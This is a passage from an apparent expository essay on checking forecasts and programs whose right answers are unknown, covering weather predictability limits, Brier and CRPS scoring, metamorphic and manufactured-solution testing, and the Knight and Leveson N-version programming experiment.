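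Models of the Earth are similarly open, meaning that they rely on incomplete information. Nobody knows all the inputs, and averaging over a grid box loses the variation inside it. The measurements also depend on assumptions about the instruments. If a model's output disagrees with observations, the error may come from the inputs, the averaging or the assumptions about the instruments.

Agreement with observations doesn't prove a model right either, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. Suppose a model makes sunshine heat the ground 3 degrees too much and clouds cool it 3 degrees too much. It will match the thermometer on a typical day but be 3 degrees too warm in a cloudless drought. Some modellers try to guard against this by tuning a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model nearly always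 needs more tuning after the test, so the second half gets used for tuning too.

They conclude that observations can confirm a model to some degree but can never show that it is true. Other modellers disagree about the terminology. Rykiel (1996) reports that some authors consider validation essential, others consider it impossible, and others hold that models can only be invalidated.

Oreskes and colleagues set a very high standard, and they accept that no general claim about nature can meet it. They are often concerned with models that are used to justify public decisions, such as those that predict how toxic or radioactive waste will spread underground. Nobody can wait to see whether a prediction about a waste site's distant future comes true, but forecasters can compare a weather model with the weather every day and so gather much more confirmation for it.

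Their conclusion is also about models, while the third claim is about the weather on one day, 1 July. A forecast of rain for that day may be right or wrong whether the model behind it is false or excellent.

### Why the forecast cannot carry a certificate

The two numbers in a greatest common divisor problem determine the answer, and the verifier has both. Nobody has the complete input for a weather forecast. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, and every measurement has some error, so many different states of the atmosphere fit the observations made on 1 June.

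Suppose that two of these states, A and B, fit the observations equally well, but A leads to rain in Oslo on 1 July and B leads to a dry day. The company receives the same observations in both cases, so it would send the same certificate. If the certificate is for rain and the true state is B, a verifier that accepts it accepts a false claim. An interactive proof would not help, because the company cannot answer questions about differences it cannot observe. Lorenz (1975) argues that if observations can't identify the true starting state of the weather, there is no basis for saying which later state will follow.

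This argument depends on small differences growing. Astronomers can predict an eclipse 30 days ahead because small errors in the positions of the Earth and Moon hardly matter over a month. Lorenz (1982) notes that the atmosphere never settles into a completely periodic pattern, which is enough to show it is unstable. Researchers can't tell from this how soon the uncertainty becomes large, so they estimate it by running models from slightly different starting states.

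In a simple example, suppose that the first temperature error is 0.1 degrees and that it doubles every two days. After t days the error is

0.1 × 2^(t/2) degrees.

If a forecast's temperature error starts at 0.1 degrees and doubles every two days, it reaches 10 degrees when 2^(t/2) = 100, which gives t = 2 × log₂ 100, or about 13.3 days. The error can't keep doubling after that, because temperatures vary within a limited range. If we treat a forecast with a 10-degree error as useless, halving the initial error delays that point by two days.

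| First error, in degrees | Days until the error reaches 10 degrees |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 15.3 |
| 0.01 | 19.9 |
| 0.001 | 26.6 |
| 0.0003 | 30.0 |

A useful forecast for day 30 would therefore need an initial error more than 300 times smaller. That may be unrealistic, but nothing in the example rules it out, and even smaller errors would allow longer forecasts.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

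Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids can't be forecast beyond a fixed range, however much the starting measurements improve. Tim Palmer, in Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, distinguishes this argument from the better-known model that Lorenz published in 1963. The 1969 argument depends on how motions of different sizes affect each other, which the equations of the 1963 model don't describe. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) reviews historical evidence that Lorenz meant "butterfly effect" to describe this absolute limit, not merely sensitivity to the starting state.

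Small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. An error in the position of a small cloud soon spoils the forecast for the clouds around it, then for the storm they belong to, and eventually for the pattern of winds across a continent. Observing smaller features delays this, but each improvement in detail gains less time than the one before.

The gain depends on how energy is divided between motions of different sizes. Let k be the number of waves of a given size that fit around the globe, and suppose that the energy E(k) is proportional to k^(−p). The typical speed of these motions is proportional to the square root of k × E(k), and their size is proportional to 1/k. Dividing size by speed gives the time in which they change:

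time ∝ k^((p − 3)/2).

If p = 5/3, a value that occurs in many turbulent flows, the time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Motions half as large then change in 0.63 of the time. Suppose an error takes T days to spread from one size to the largest, which is twice as large. The step before that takes 0.63T, the one before it 0.40T, and so on. Even an error that starts at an infinitely small size reaches the largest motions after

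T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) = 2.7T.

If T were 5 days, the limit would be about 13.5 days. If p is 3 or more, smaller motions do not change faster, and the sum has no upper limit.

With the values Lorenz chose for the atmosphere, his model gave a prediction range of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for large weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

The main objection to Lorenz's model, explained in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a flow with p = 5/3. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites another criticism, which Lorenz later acknowledged, that the model omits the process by which storms draw energy from temperature differences and the processes that dissipate energy. Durran and Gingrich (2014)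 suggest that errors already covering large areas may often limit regional forecasts before errors in the smallest motions have had time to spread.

### Estimates of about two weeks

Vonich and Hakim trace the two-week figure to another source, a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

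Later researchers used much more detailed models. Zhang and colleagues ran the ECMWF model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made one set of ten runs whose starting states differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the observations. In a second set, the differences were a tenth as large. All the runs used the same model, so only the starting states could make them diverge.

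The anomaly correlation measures a forecast's skill by comparing its predicted departures from normal conditions with the departures that occur. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a forecast with no skill, and forecasters usually count 0.6 as useful. The standard version uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show the large weather systems. By this measure, ECMWF forecasts were useful for about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier.

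Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the starting error tenfold would extend the forecast range by up to five days, a little less than the 6.6 days in the example above. One of their runs shows how fast forecasts can diverge. Their main 15-day forecast missed a cold spell that hit northern Europe in early January 2016, and a run with a tiny change to the starting state produced slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States.

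Estimates like this depend on the model being accurate, and Zhang and colleagues could do only one pair of runs with a finer model from the United States. Vonich and Hakim cite similar experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Model faults also worsen real forecasts. In *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, Orrell (2002) notes that errors in 500-hectopascal heights can double in 1.5 days or less. He adds that model faults contribute more than errors in the starting state when error is measured by total energy.

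### Machine-learned models and the limit

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast. They took two starting times for each day of 2020, 732 in all, from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a model. From each starting time they

1. ran GraphCast forward;
2. compared its forecast with the weather that ERA5 shows for the following days;
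3. worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would reduce the error;
4. made those changes and ran the forecast again.

They repeated this hundreds of times for each case, at first trying to match only two days of weather and eventually 14. The adjusted starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts kept some statistically significant skill to day 33.

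Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. They think the atmosphere's large-scale motions are predictable for at least this long, and that errors in the small motions may have little effect on the large ones.

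Their figures are also compatible with a shorter limit. In the 14-day experiment, the errors grew after day 14 much as they do early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after the last weather used in the adjustment. In the 32-day experiment, all 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the period used for the adjustment. It is still surprising that changing only the starting state could keep the model close to the real weather for a month, since the adjusted numbers amounted to 1.6 percent of the numbers they had to match. If Lorenz's limit held as it is usually stated, no starting state should be able to do this.

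Another objection is that the changes may compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. The adjustment reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the gap, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the changes correct for errors in both the starting state and GraphCast.

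Small changes to an input can also trigger quirks of a neural network. For example, changing one pixel can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Vonich and Hakim think this is unlikely here, because the average change is physically sensible: it strengthens the circulation of air in the tropics. Separate balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this circulation. Improvements were similar in twelve cases that used a different reconstruction of past weather.

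Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a reason to be cautious about inferring the limits of the atmosphere's predictability from such networks. Very small differences between starting states grow much more slowly in neural networks trained on weather records than in physical models, where they grow extremely fast at first. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The networks learn how these motions affect the large-scale weather on average, but not how errors in them spread.

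They tested the explanation on a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables predicted those variables about seven times better than networks trained on everything. Only networks trained on complete or nearly complete data reproduced the fast growth of small errors.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It has four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the 24-hour network alone, the forecasts stayed skillful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. With the 1-hour network alone, small errors grew much more like they do in a physical model, but the forecasts stayed skillful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may simply be because a ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the 1-hour network and ten with the 24-hour network, which gives the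 network's own errors more chances to build up.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to run the weather backwards. A physical model soon breaks down when run in reverse, because processes that normally smooth out small errors then amplify them. The networks' predictions remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests that the networks had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

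The slow growth of errors in GraphCast may therefore reflect its training data, so it is weak evidence that the atmosphere behaves the same way. This objection doesn't fully account for Vonich and Hakim's comparison of their forecasts with the real weather. But neither result lets the customer in Oslo check the forecast on 1 June.

### Checking the forecast when the day comes

If the company says definitely that it will rain, the customer can check on 2 July. They should agree beforehand on what counts as rain in Oslo, so that neither can change the standard after seeing the result. They might require at least 0.2 millimetres in a named gauge from one midnight to the next.

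One correct forecast is poor evidence of skill. If rain falls on 40 percent of July days, a company that always forecasts rain will be right 40 percent of the time.

Forecasters often give a probability of rain. They may run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and report the share in which it rains. If 20 of 50 runs have rain in Oslo, they might announce a 40 percent chance. One day's weather can't show that this forecast was wrong, because a single day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

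The usual way to judge probability forecasts over many days is the Brier score. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, where f is the forecast probability of rain and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. If a company forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain on 50 days, of which 40 are wet, and a 20 percent chance on another 50, of which 10 are wet, its score is 0.16.

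| Forecast | Weather | Days | (f − o)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | wet | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 80% | dry | 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 20% | wet | 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| 20% | dry | 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 |

The total is 16, so the score is 16/100 = 0.16. A forecaster who said 50 percent every day would score 0.25. Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles these scores to 0.32 and 0.50.

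Brier wanted a score that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. If the true chance of rain is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when f = p. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent expects a score of 0.16 for forecasting 80 percent and 0.20 for forecasting 100 percent.

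Brier tried the method on real forecasts. In one set of 85, the forecasters' probabilities tended to be too high. When they gave at least an 80 percent chance of rain, it rained only about half the time. They could have improved their score by adjusting their scale.

But matching probabilities to frequencies is not enough for a good score. In the example, half of the 100 days were wet, so a constant forecast of 50 percent matches the frequency exactly. It scores worse because it does not separate wet days from dry ones.

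### What a good record supports

A score of 0.16 is evidence that the company's forecasting system has skill, but it doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will match the weather. No rain fell on 10 of the 50 days with an 80 percent forecast, and nobody could have told from the probability which days those would be. Even if the system is working perfectly, the next day with an 80 percent forecast could also be dry.

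A forecasting record gives an average over past cases, unlike a proof with a soundness error, whose guarantee holds for each input separately. Applying the record to a new case requires assuming that the new case resembles the past ones. A system may do well in ordinary weather and badly in an unprecedented heatwave. The record must also be for the same range, since a good score on next-day forecasts is little evidence about forecasts for day 30.

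A short record also leaves the long-run frequency uncertain. If the 50 days were independent, 40 wet ones would be compatible with a frequency of roughly 67 to 89 percent. Neighbouring days often have similar weather, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent days. Vonich and Hakim started their 61 longest forecasts six days apart and found a correlation of 0.08 between successive errors. When they tested the forecasts' skill, they therefore treated the 61 cases as about 52 independent ones.

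The company also has to count every forecast it issued. If it published ten sets of forecasts under different names, one might score well by luck. A proof of execution can show that the new forecast came from the same model as the forecasts in the company's record.

### A season and a single day

Seasonal forecasts can have skill even when nobody can predict the weather on any particular day of the season. The sea warms and cools slowly, so an unusually warm patch of ocean in June may still be there in August and make rain more likely throughout the summer.

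Suppose it normally rains on 30 percent of days in a 90-day season, and a warm sea raises this to 40 percent. The expected number of wet days goes from 27 to 36. If each day's weather were independent, the number in a normal season would typically vary by about four days either way, so an increase of nine would stand out. But wet days tend to come in runs, which makes the total vary more.

On any single day in the warm-sea season, dry weather is still more likely than rain. By the formula above, changing the forecast from 30 to 40 percent improves that day's expected Brier score by (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01. A forecaster may therefore have good evidence that the summer will be wetter than usual, but would need much stronger evidence to promise rain on 1 July.

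No certificate can prove a seasonal forecast right on the day it is issued. Forecasters can later check it against the season's measurements, such as total rainfall, but they get only one summer a year, so a useful record takes decades to build. Testing a model on past summers is faster, but the test is valid only if nobody used data from those summers to develop the model.

### Scoring physical and machine-learned models

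Forecast centres are adopting machine-learned models for everyday use. ECMWF has developed one called AIFS, and *AICON* (2026) describes another global model in operation. Forecasters can score these models the same way as physical ones, because scoring requires only the forecasts and the weather that followed.

The choice of score depends on the kind of forecast. Guidance from the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research lists different methods for definite forecasts, probabilities and forecasts in words. A common choice for single forecasts of quantities such as temperature is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. Wilson's Environment Canada slides, *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, cover the Brier score and several other measures for probabilities.

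The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a whole ensemble. It is the average distance between the ensemble's values and the observed value, minus half the average distance between the ensemble's own values. Lower scores are better. Suppose three runs give temperatures of 10, 12 and 14 degrees and the observed temperature is 13. Their distances from 13 are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The average distance between two runs, counting each run paired with itself, is 1.78, and half of that is 0.89. The score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. A single forecast of 12 degrees would score 1, the same as its error.

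Forecasters can use a rank histogram to check whether an ensemble's spread is realistic. For each day, they sort the runs by predicted value and note where the observed value falls among them. With 50 runs there are 51 possible positions, and each should occur about equally often. If the observed value keeps falling outside the range of the runs, the ensemble's spread is too narrow.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which machine-learned models outperform the best physical models for up to ten days on measures such as root-mean-square error and CRPS. The machine-learned models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. We can infer little from these results about the weather in Oslo on day 30.

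A forecast can also have a low root-mean-square error and still be faulty. Suppose 8 millimetres of rain fall in one of four districts and none in the others. One model forecasts the right storm in the wrong district, and another forecasts 2 millimetres everywhere. The first has an average squared error of 32 and the second only 12, even though it contains no storm. Designers often train neural networks to minimise squared error, which can favour smooth forecasts like the second. Vonich and Hakim therefore also measured how much variation their forecasts contained, to rule out smoothing as the reason for the improvement.

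The data used to score forecasts can also favour one model. Researchers often use ERA5, a dataset produced partly by a physical model, and many neural networks were trained on it. It would be better to use data independent of both the physical model and the networks, such as readings from weather stations that were not used to produce ERA5 or train the networks.

Chen and colleagues compared the physics of four machine-learned ensemble models with that of ECMWF's physical ensemble, using 50 runs of each over five days from 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences between runs spread from small features to larger ones, as they should. But three of the four did not reproduce the expected transfer of energy from small motions to large ones. In the fourth, which combines physical equations with a neural network, the runs differed far too little at a scale of about 400 kilometres. The comparison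 covers only one starting date, but it shows that a model can forecast skilfully and still represent parts of the atmosphere wrongly.

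## Partial checks for programs whose right answers are unknown

The customer in Oslo can read a rain gauge on 2 July, but many other programs give answers that nobody will ever compare with the truth. An oil company may use a program to turn echoes from under the seabed into a picture of the rock layers there, but it can't dig up the whole seabed to check the picture. Its programmers can still look for mistakes, because they know some facts that any right answer must fit.

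In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output on a test is right. It may be a table of answers, an expert, or a check like the one for greatest common divisors. Often testers have none, which is known as the oracle problem. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. She described three classes:

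- programs written to find an answer that nobody has;
- programs with so much output that nobody can check all of it;
- programs whose testers have misunderstood what the program should do.

Testers who have misunderstood the task do have an oracle, but it is an oracle for a different program.

Weyuker suggested writing a second program for the same task, a "pseudo-oracle", and comparing the outputs. Testers can also use simple inputs with known answers, although mistakes are often in the code that handles complicated inputs. They can reject implausible outputs, such as a negative number of employees, without knowing the right figure. Weyuker wanted every program's documentation to record how the testers chose their inputs, how fully they met their own criteria, what the inputs and outputs were, and why they accepted those outputs.

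### Special cases with known answers

Suppose a program computes the speed v of a boat from the equation

dv/dt = q(t) − v²,

where q(t) is the push of the engine at time t and v² is the drag of the water, in suitable units. If the engine's push varies, there is usually no simple formula for the speed. But there is one if the engine is off and the boat starts at speed 1:

v = 1/(1 + t).

At t = 1 the speed should be 0.5. If the programmer typed v instead of v² for the drag, the program will give about 0.37, so the test exposes the mistake.

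A boat at rest with its engine off is another special case with a known answer, since it stays at rest. That test can't expose this mistake, because 0² = 0. Neither test uses the part of the program that handles the engine, so a program that read the engine's push in the wrong units would pass both.

### Manufactured solutions

Testers can get a known answer for a harder case by choosing the answer first and then working out which problem it solves. For the boat, the steps are:

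1. Choose a formula for the speed, such as v = 2 + t.
2. Substitute it into the equation. The speed grows at a rate of 1, so 1 = q(t) − (2 + t)², which gives q(t) = 1 + (2 + t)².
3. Run the program with this push and a starting speed of 2.
4. Compare its output with 2 + t.

It doesn't matter that no real engine pushes like this, because the test is about whether the program solves the equation.

Suppose the program takes steps of half a unit of time. At the start, the push is 5 and the drag is 4, so the speed grows at a rate of 1 and reaches 2.5 after one step. The push is then 7.25 and the drag is 6.25, so the speed reaches 3 after the second step. Both speeds match the formula. The program with the typing mistake computes a drag of 2 at the start, so the speed grows at a rate of 3 and reaches 3.5 after one step.

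A poorly chosen formula can miss a fault. The constant speed v = 1 requires a push of 1, and the faulty program passes that test because 1² = 1. Testers therefore choose formulas that make every term of the equation matter. They also prefer curves to straight lines. A program that moves in steps follows a straight line exactly but makes small errors on a curve, and those errors should shrink at a known rate as the steps get shorter.

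A manufactured solution can't show whether drag really grows with the square of the speed. It can also miss an error if the tester copies the equation from the faulty program. The tester would then derive a push of 1 + (2 + t), and the program would pass the test at the start by computing 3 − 2 = 1. Deriving the push from the published equation avoids this problem.

### Conserved quantities

In many physical systems some total stays the same. For example, suppose three identical blocks sit in a row, insulated from everything else, with temperatures of 8, 0 and 0 degrees. At each step, a quarter of the difference between two neighbours flows from the hotter block to the colder one. After one step the temperatures are 6, 2 and 0, which still add up to 8 because no heat has left the row.

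A common programming mistake is to overwrite old values too early. The program changes the first block to 6, then uses 6 instead of 8 to calculate the flow into the second block, getting 1.5. The third block then receives a quarter of 1.5. The temperatures are 6, 1.5 and 0.375, which add up to 7.875, so some heat has been lost.

This check works on a million blocks as well as on three, and testers don't need to know the right temperatures. But it would accept a program that moved an eighth of the difference instead of a quarter, or one that moved no heat at all. Rounding also changes the total slightly, so testers have to decide how large a discrepancy to allow.

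A program can also make the check useless by correcting its own total. If it multiplies every temperature by 8/7.875 at the end of the step, the total is 8 again, but the individual temperatures are still wrong. Modellers sometimes make such corrections to stop small losses from building up over a long run. They then need a different test for the code that moves the heat.

### Metamorphic relations

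Even when nobody knows the right answer for an input, it may be possible to say how the answer should change when the input changes. Multiplying two numbers by k, for example, multiplies their greatest common divisor by k:

gcd(ka, kb) = k × gcd(a, b).

If y is the greatest common divisor of a and b, then ky is the greatest common divisor of ka and kb for any positive integer k. This follows from Bézout's identity, which gives integers z and w such that za + wb = y. Since y divides a and b, ky divides ka and kb, and the same z and w certify ky as the greatest common divisor because z(ka) + w(kb) = ky.

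Testers call this a metamorphic relation. They run the program on one input, change the input, run it again, and check whether the two outputs fit the relation. The faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, which returns the first remainder below 10, gives 6 for (24, 18). For (48, 36) the remainders are 12 and 0, so it returns 0. Doubling both inputs should have doubled the output to 12, so the relation fails and the program must contain an error. The failure doesn't show which output is wrong, though in this case it was the second.

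A program that always returns the smaller of its two inputs passes this test for every pair of numbers and every k, because multiplying both inputs by k also multiplies the smaller one by k. But for (212, 159) it returns 159, when the greatest common divisor is 53. Passing the test, however many times, therefore doesn't prove that any particular answer is right.

A different relation exposes this program. Adding one number to the other leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged:

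gcd(a, b) = gcd(a, a + b).

For (212, 371), the program returns 212 instead of 159.

With enough relations, a tester can pin down the answer completely. Suppose a program f satisfies both of these relations on every input, and also gives the same answer when its inputs change places. Then

f(212, 159) = f(53, 159) = f(53, 106) = f(53, 53) = 53 × f(1, 1).

A program that returned five times the greatest common divisor would still satisfy all three relations. Adding the special case f(1, 1) = 1 rules it out. The same argument works for every pair, so only the greatest common divisor satisfies all four conditions. But a tester can try only some inputs, and a program may break a relation on the others. A tester who checked every link in the chain for (212, 159) would be running a slow version of Euclid's algorithm and would have little need for the program.

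The rule used earlier to check modular exponentiation, a^b × a^f = a^(b+f), is also a metamorphic relation. For this relation, there is a proof that random tests will probably expose a wrong answer. Most relations used in testing have no such proof.

A relation can also be false, even if it seems obvious. The boat's speed v is steady when the push q equals v², so four times the push gives twice the steady speed. Doubling the push multiplies the steady speed by only about 1.41, so a correct program would fail a test that requires the speed to double.

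### What a pass is worth

If a relation is true of every right answer and the tester has allowed for rounding, one failure proves that the program has an error. What a pass proves depends on which errors would have made the program fail. Three faulty programs for the row of blocks give the following results:

| Program | Equal temperatures stay equal | Total stays the same | Reversing the row reverses the result | (8, 0, 0) becomes (6, 2, 0) |
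|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves an eighth instead of a quarter | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| overwrites old values too early | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| moves no heat | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The hand calculation in the last column exposes all three, but nobody can do it for a million blocks.

A tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should raise their confidence that a program is right. Suppose the tester starts with even odds that the program is right and thinks a check would expose 30 percent of the faults it might have. A right program always passes, and a faulty one passes with probability 0.7. After a pass, the program is right with probability 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 59 percent. If a second check would expose a different 30 percent, passing both raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 71 percent. If the second check would expose the same faults as the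 first, the probability stays at 59 percent.

The 30 percent is a guess, but testers can get a better estimate by putting deliberate mistakes into copies of the program and counting how many the check catches. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that the deliberate mistakes resemble the ones programmers make.

### Comparing two programs

Comparing a program's answers with those of a second program could in principle expose almost any fault in the first. The comparison misses an error only when both programs give the same wrong answer. If each program is wrong on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will be wrong on only one input in a million.

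Engineers have also used this idea in running systems. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. In Gothenburg, the Swedish State Railways switched signals to red when two programs gave different results.

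These examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers working separately would make some of the same mistakes. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other.

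Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran them on one million more random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the trusted program's.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened about 127 times. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and the result far exceeded what that level requires.

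Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. By chance they would have shared about two failures, but they shared 325. Another Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. A vote among those three programs would have had no correct majority on any of those inputs.

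Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would reveal an error. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how many errors a comparison would have missed. But the launch decision is either yes or no, so two programs that both get it wrong must give the same answer.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works with exact arithmetic, but rounded to three decimal places, the cosines of half a degree and one degree are both 1.000. Several others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

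### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph called the experiment's programming casual and its testing inadequate. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that the six-page specification described a problem too small to give programmers much room for different designs. In a later UCLA study with a 64-page specification, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

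In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA study had not tested independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the longer specification told programmers which algorithms to use and so left less room for different designs. A NASA-led study, in which Kelly took part, did test independence and also rejected it.

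The reply also compares how often single programs failed with how often votes among three of them failed:

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult, so his rates are hard to compare with the others. In the two large experiments, voting reduced failures by factors of about 17 and 30. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a vote among three programs still failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with about one per million if the programs had been independent.

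Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result when it needs one has also failed. That is a good answer for an aircraft in flight, but less so for a tester, who can treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate.

The critics may be right that better methods would reduce shared faults, but they had no experiment to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem. The programs they tested were no more than about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, one programmer with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as a beginner's.

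The dispute matters most when failure would be deadly. Regulators in the United States expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

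### Nine programs for one seabed

Les Hatton and Andy Roberts made a similar comparison with commercial software. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and process the echoes to locate rock layers. Because the companies compete, they had developed their software in secret, often from the same published mathematics. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how nine of these packages processed the same data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting the user could choose.

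The packages agreed to within 0.001 percent after reading the data. After several more steps they differed by about 8 percent, and by the time a geologist would look at the results, the spread was around 100 percent. Hatton and Roberts had already corrected for a common mistake, in which a program looks up a value one or two places away from the right one in a list.

Rounding can't explain most of the disagreement, as a comparison of several sources of error shows:

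| What changes between runs | Significant figures that agree |
|---|---|
| nothing but single-precision rounding | 6 |
| the same package on different computers | 4 |
| the same package as its developers keep changing it | 1 to 2 |
| different packages | 1 |

Geologists needed two or three significant figures for some of their conclusions. Hatton warns that the differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

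Hatton and Roberts reported several discrepancies to the packages' developers, who found a fault each time and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. No single package caused the spread, since different packages were furthest from the rest at different stages. The results also fell into clusters instead of differing randomly, so a user couldn't assume that averaging the nine results would cancel the errors, or that the largest cluster was right.

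Greg Wilson's 2021 review of such studies, *How Reliable is Scientific Software*, quotes an estimate from Hatton and Roberts's 1994 paper that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, an average for one industry. The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how far wrong its output is. Hatton notes in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers have studied the number of faults much more than the size of the errors in the output.

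### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Two programs may also give different results because they are solving different problems. Wilson describes a comparison of five programs that turn sonar echoes into maps of the seafloor. The maps often differed by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in the strength of the echo. Some of the differences came from how the programs did their calculations, and others from different scientific assumptions. The developers could tell these apart only by comparing intermediate results.

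Results can differ even more when people must interpret the question themselves. Wilson also cites an experiment in which analysts used one dataset to test how gender and professional status affect how much scientists talk in meetings. The analysts could choose how to measure status, for example by job title or citations. Among the 29 analyses that passed a quality check, some found significant effects in opposite directions. A programmer looking for a coding error would learn little from such a comparison until the analysts had agreed on what to measure.

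Programs written separately can also agree very well. Density functional theory is a method for calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics, and many research groups have written their own software for it. NSC's *Paper Highlight* (2016) reports on a large comparison published in *Science*, which found that different programs reach the same answer for solids if the settings are precise enough. This agreement is good evidence against coding errors that affect only one program. It can't reveal errors caused by an approximation that all of the programs share, so researchers have to look for those by comparing the calculations with measurements.

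The main practical objection to writing a second program used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions written from the same specification. But versions from one model may share that model's misunderstandings, much as the students shared gaps in their geometry. Experimenters could measure this as Knight and Leveson did, by choosing a problem for which they have a trusted program and counting how often several versions fail on the same input.

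## Checking the answers of trained AI models

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment wrote their programs from a specification and could have explained every line, whereas a neural network gets its weights through training. Its developers start with random weights, compare the network's outputs with examples of good ones, and adjust the weights a little to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network works on most inputs, but nobody can say what each of its millions or billions of weights is for.

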